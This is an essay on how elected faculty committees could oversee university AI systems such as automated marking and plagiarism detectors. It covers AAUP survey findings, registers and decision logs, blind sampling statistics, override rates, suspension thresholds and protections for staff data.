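In December 2024, the AAUP invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to answer a survey, and about 500 did. Of these, 71% said administrators overwhelmingly led decisions and initiatives on AI. When it announced the report, the AAUP quoted a complaint that nobody had consulted faculty about what administrators "thought was only a tech decision".

The random invitations are a strength, but nine in ten people invited did not reply. About 355 people gave the 71% answer. The true figure among those invited could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the people who didn't reply agreed, to 97%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible. Members who were annoyed about AI were probably more likely to respond, and the AAUP acknowledges that the results may not represent its members or academic workers in general.

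A second AAUP report, published in December 2026, drew on a qualitative survey of more than 200 faculty members conducted in April. Whitford (2026) says in *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use, Report Finds* that respondents described heavier workloads, worse learning and more surveillance on campus. Several used AI to replace teaching assistants, graders and office support that their universities no longer provided. The EDU Ledger's *Faculty Turn to AI to Offset Staffing Cuts and Growing Workloads* (2026) adds that respondents were concerned about their limited input into technology investments, a complaint also raised in 2024. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common any of this is.

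In the second survey, a tenure-track academic in science or engineering said they used AI "for everything", including grading papers. If a lecturer does this through a personal account, the committee's review of university contracts would miss it. The committee could ask departments to report such use, but lecturers will be reluctant to admit it if they expect punishment.

### Existing committees mostly advise

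Portland State University has one of the better documented AI groups. It formed a task force on generative AI in summer 2023 and turned it into a working group the following spring. Its members include faculty, a representative of a faculty senate committee, and staff from the offices for academic innovation and information technology. All three annotators in the 79-university audit gave Portland State full marks for having such a group. Cornell, Stanford and the University of Michigan have also set up task forces or committees to assess risks and make recommendations.

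Teleki and colleagues do not describe any of these bodies as elected or able to cancel a contract. They add that universities rarely include students in such structures, and that there is little systematic evidence on whether such participation works or lasts. The full AAUP model therefore appears untested. Portland State's group suggests that a university can bring the right people together and keep them meeting beyond the first emergency, but it is not evidence that the university would let them switch off a system.

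*Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026) describes a contract article that the union at Rutgers proposed in late April, after surveying its members. It covers staff's say over technology, freedom from surveillance, transparency and institutional accountability. Britt Paris teaches at Rutgers and chaired the two AAUP committees that produced the 2025 and 2026 reports. The article was still a proposal in June. If Rutgers accepted it, staff could enforce it through the contract, whereas a university can usually ignore an advisory committee.

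### A register of systems and a log of decisions

The AAUP's list of powers does not specify which figures the committee should collect. The committee would first need a list of the university's AI systems. Each entry could state what the system recommends, whom it affects, who can override it, who can suspend it, when the contract ends and when someone last checked its accuracy. Sacramento State's settlement with its union required a list of existing uses of AI, which could serve as a starting point.

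A register that lists only products sold as AI would miss many relevant systems. In the AAUP's first survey, only 15% of respondents said they had to use AI, but nearly 81% had to use systems such as the Canvas teaching platform or Google's office software. The AAUP notes that these include predictive analytics even when the AI features are turned off. It would be safer to register anything that scores, ranks, flags or makes recommendations about a person.

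The committee would also need a decision log for each system with serious consequences. The log should record the recommendation, the decision, the reason, the model version, and whether the reviewer saw the AI's output before forming her own view. The committee would need the last two to tell whether errors rose after an update and whether a reviewer who agreed with the AI had judged independently. The log should also allow the result of any appeal to be added later. The EU's AI Act will require universities to keep some logs for six months, but the committee might want to keep its logs for a full academic year so that it can compare one exam season with the next.

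### Checking a random sample of 60

Suppose a university uses AI to mark 1,000 exam answers, and examiners approve the marks. The committee draws 60 answers at random and has experienced markers mark them without seeing the AI's mark or the final one. If a share *p* of all the marks is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one wrong mark is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5% are wrong, the chance for a sample of 60 is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

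The last column of the table gives the chance of finding four or more errors, which matters when deciding whether to suspend the system.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance of at least one error in 60 | Chance of at least four errors in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | Under 1% |
| 2% | 70% | 3% |
| 5% | 95% | 35% |
| 10% | Over 99% | 86% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 60 is therefore decent evidence that fewer than 5% of the decisions are wrong, but not that all of them are right. To have a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of decisions, the committee would need to check about 300. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If three of the 60 were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

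The sample has to come from all the decisions, including those nobody questioned. The committee also has to define "wrong", because two good markers often differ by a few points. It could count a mark as wrong if the mark differs from the blind mark by more than an agreed amount and a third marker sides with the blind mark.

Blind checks work less well for some other systems. A second reader can't establish who wrote an essay, so the committee could not measure a detector's error rate by having flagged essays re-read. The committee could instead run the detector on essays that students had written under supervision, where every flag would be false. For a dropout score, it could compare past predictions with what happened to the students, although any help they received would distort the comparison.

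### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Counting overrides takes much less work than blind checking, so managers may be tempted to rely on it. Suppose three departments each use AI to produce 1,000 draft marks, and examiners in each override 20.

| Department | Wrong draft marks | Overrides | Errors that got through, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Biology | 80 | 20 | 60 |
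| Law | 200 | 20 | 180 |

All three departments have an override rate of 2%, so nobody could tell them apart by that rate. But the examiners in history may have caught every error, while those in law missed at least nine in ten.

Once the committee has both the error rate and the override rate, it can calculate the minimum share of errors that get through. In Biology, a blind check finds that 8% of the AI's draft marks are wrong, and examiners override 2%. Even if every override corrected a real error, examiners fixed only two of every eight errors, so at least three-quarters got through. If examiners also overrode some correct marks, even more errors got through. In general, when the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and staff override a share *o*, at least (*e* − *o*)/*e* of the errors get through.

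If the 8% estimate came from 16 errors in a sample of 200, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 13%. Even at 5%, at least three-fifths of the errors would have got past the examiners' checks, so the committee could be confident that those checks were not working well.

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. If 8% of the marks were wrong and examiners overrode 8%, they might have corrected every error, or they might have changed only correct marks and missed every error. To find out, the committee would have to include some overridden marks in the blind check.

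### Errors by group, and the results of appeals

An acceptable average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 10% of students have a disability that affects their writing, and the AI marks 20% of their answers wrongly. A random sample of 60 answers would contain about six from these students, and the chance that all six were marked correctly is roughly one in four. The committee should draw a separate sample from any group it has reason to worry about. This may require sensitive data, so someone outside the department could match the records and give the committee only the totals.

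Appeals point to faults that a random sample can miss. If five students in one course win appeals because the AI ignored their handwritten diagrams, the committee can ask for every answer with a diagram to be marked again, including those of students who didn't appeal. The number of appeals is much less informative, since it may rise when the system gets worse or when the university tells students how to appeal.

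### When to suspend a system

The committee and the university could agree on a limit before signing the contract, such as suspending AI marking if a check finds four or more errors in 60. As the earlier table shows, a system with a 10% error rate would fail about 86% of such checks, and one with a 2% error rate would fail 3%. A system with a 5% error rate would pass about two times in three, so one check a year would not be enough. The right limit depends on the harm errors could cause, since four might be tolerable in weekly quizzes but not in misconduct findings.

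Other events could also trigger a suspension, such as a supplier changing the model without notice or a department failing to keep its log. If a single failure can do serious harm, such as locking a student out of an exam, the university shouldn't wait for a sample of cases before suspending the system.

Suspending a system is easier to accept than cancelling its contract, because the university can reverse a suspension. Suspension needs a fallback, or the department will say it cannot manage without the system. In the marking example, examiners would mark by hand until the supplier fixed the fault and a new sample passed. The university would have to budget for those marking hours when it bought the system. A limit agreed in advance makes suspension harder to delay. Internal documents suggest that Australian Catholic University had known of problems with its detector for more than a year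 before it switched it off.

### How the logs could be used against staff

A decision log can show which examiners disagree with the AI most and how fast each one works. A manager who has paid for the AI may see frequent overrides as obstruction, or use quick approvals to argue for larger classes. Staff who expect this will approve doubtful marks, or leave a page open to appear to be reading it. The log would then be useless to the committee as well as unfair to staff.

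The AAUP would limit electronic monitoring to what a specified task requires, and make universities disclose their standards if they use monitoring to assess performance. It would also let people opt out of monitoring for particular sessions. If the opt-out applied to decision logs, an examiner could use it on the day she approved 200 marks without reading them, and the student she wrongly failed would have no record to use in an appeal. A better rule would be to log every decision but restrict who can see the names and for what purpose.

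The committee could receive figures by system and course, with a code in place of each examiner's name. An appeal panel could see who made the decision it was reviewing. Managers would not see individual override rates, and the university would delete the names once the appeal deadline had passed. Codes give little protection in a department with only two examiners, so the committee should combine figures from small departments before publishing them.

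These limits can also protect the few staff who are careless or biased. If an examiner identified by a code overrides the AI only to lower the marks of students with foreign names, someone has to be able to find out who she is. The university could reveal her identity only when a blind check supports the suspicion, and give her a hearing with the full data before acting.

### Cost, speed, expertise and confidentiality

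If each of the 60 answers in a blind check takes 20 minutes, one check takes 20 hours of staff time, and checking ten systems twice a year would take 400 hours. Committee members could not do this on top of their normal work, especially when many academics already complain of overload. But the cost is small compared with a large contract. California State University pays $13 million a year for ChatGPT, and 1% of that would buy 2,600 hours of checking at $50 an hour. A small college would have to check fewer systems, starting with those that can do the most harm.

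If administrators worry that a committee would be too slow for technology that changes every few months, they could set a deadline for its review, say six weeks, after which the purchase goes ahead by default. Six weeks is about 4% of a three-year contract, and getting out of a bad contract could easily take longer. Low-risk tools, such as software that drafts meeting notes, could skip the full review.

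Elected members may know little about AI, but they can compare a model's marks with human ones without understanding how the model works. They do need someone who can design a sample, and many universities employ statisticians. Having AI experts on campus is not enough, since Teleki and colleagues found almost no relationship between research output and audit results among universities that appear in a ranking of AI research. When they had a language model carry out the audit, it misplaced universities by about 16 places on average compared with the human ranking, and put Notre Dame 77th instead of fifth. The human ranking is uncertain too, but a committee would be unwise to hand its checks to an AI.

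Confidentiality is the most difficult objection. The AAUP wants staff to have access to contracts with suppliers, but suppliers may refuse to publish their prices or methods. The committee could read the contracts under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its findings, provided the supplier cannot block publication. It can measure error rates without seeing the supplier's code. Students' records need more care, particularly if other students sit on the committee. Staff who already handle misconduct files or exam scripts could prepare the samples and remove the names, but the committee should choose the cases.

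Some administrators will also suspect that elections would fill the committee with people who oppose AI on principle, and the tone of the AAUP's reports gives them some reason to. Limits agreed in advance would help with this too, because members who disliked a system would still have to find the errors before they could suspend it. In return, the university would have to act on the results even if it liked the system. Where the law gives faculty bodies only an advisory role, as in Texas, the university could still refuse to act, and the committee might have to rely on publishing its findings.
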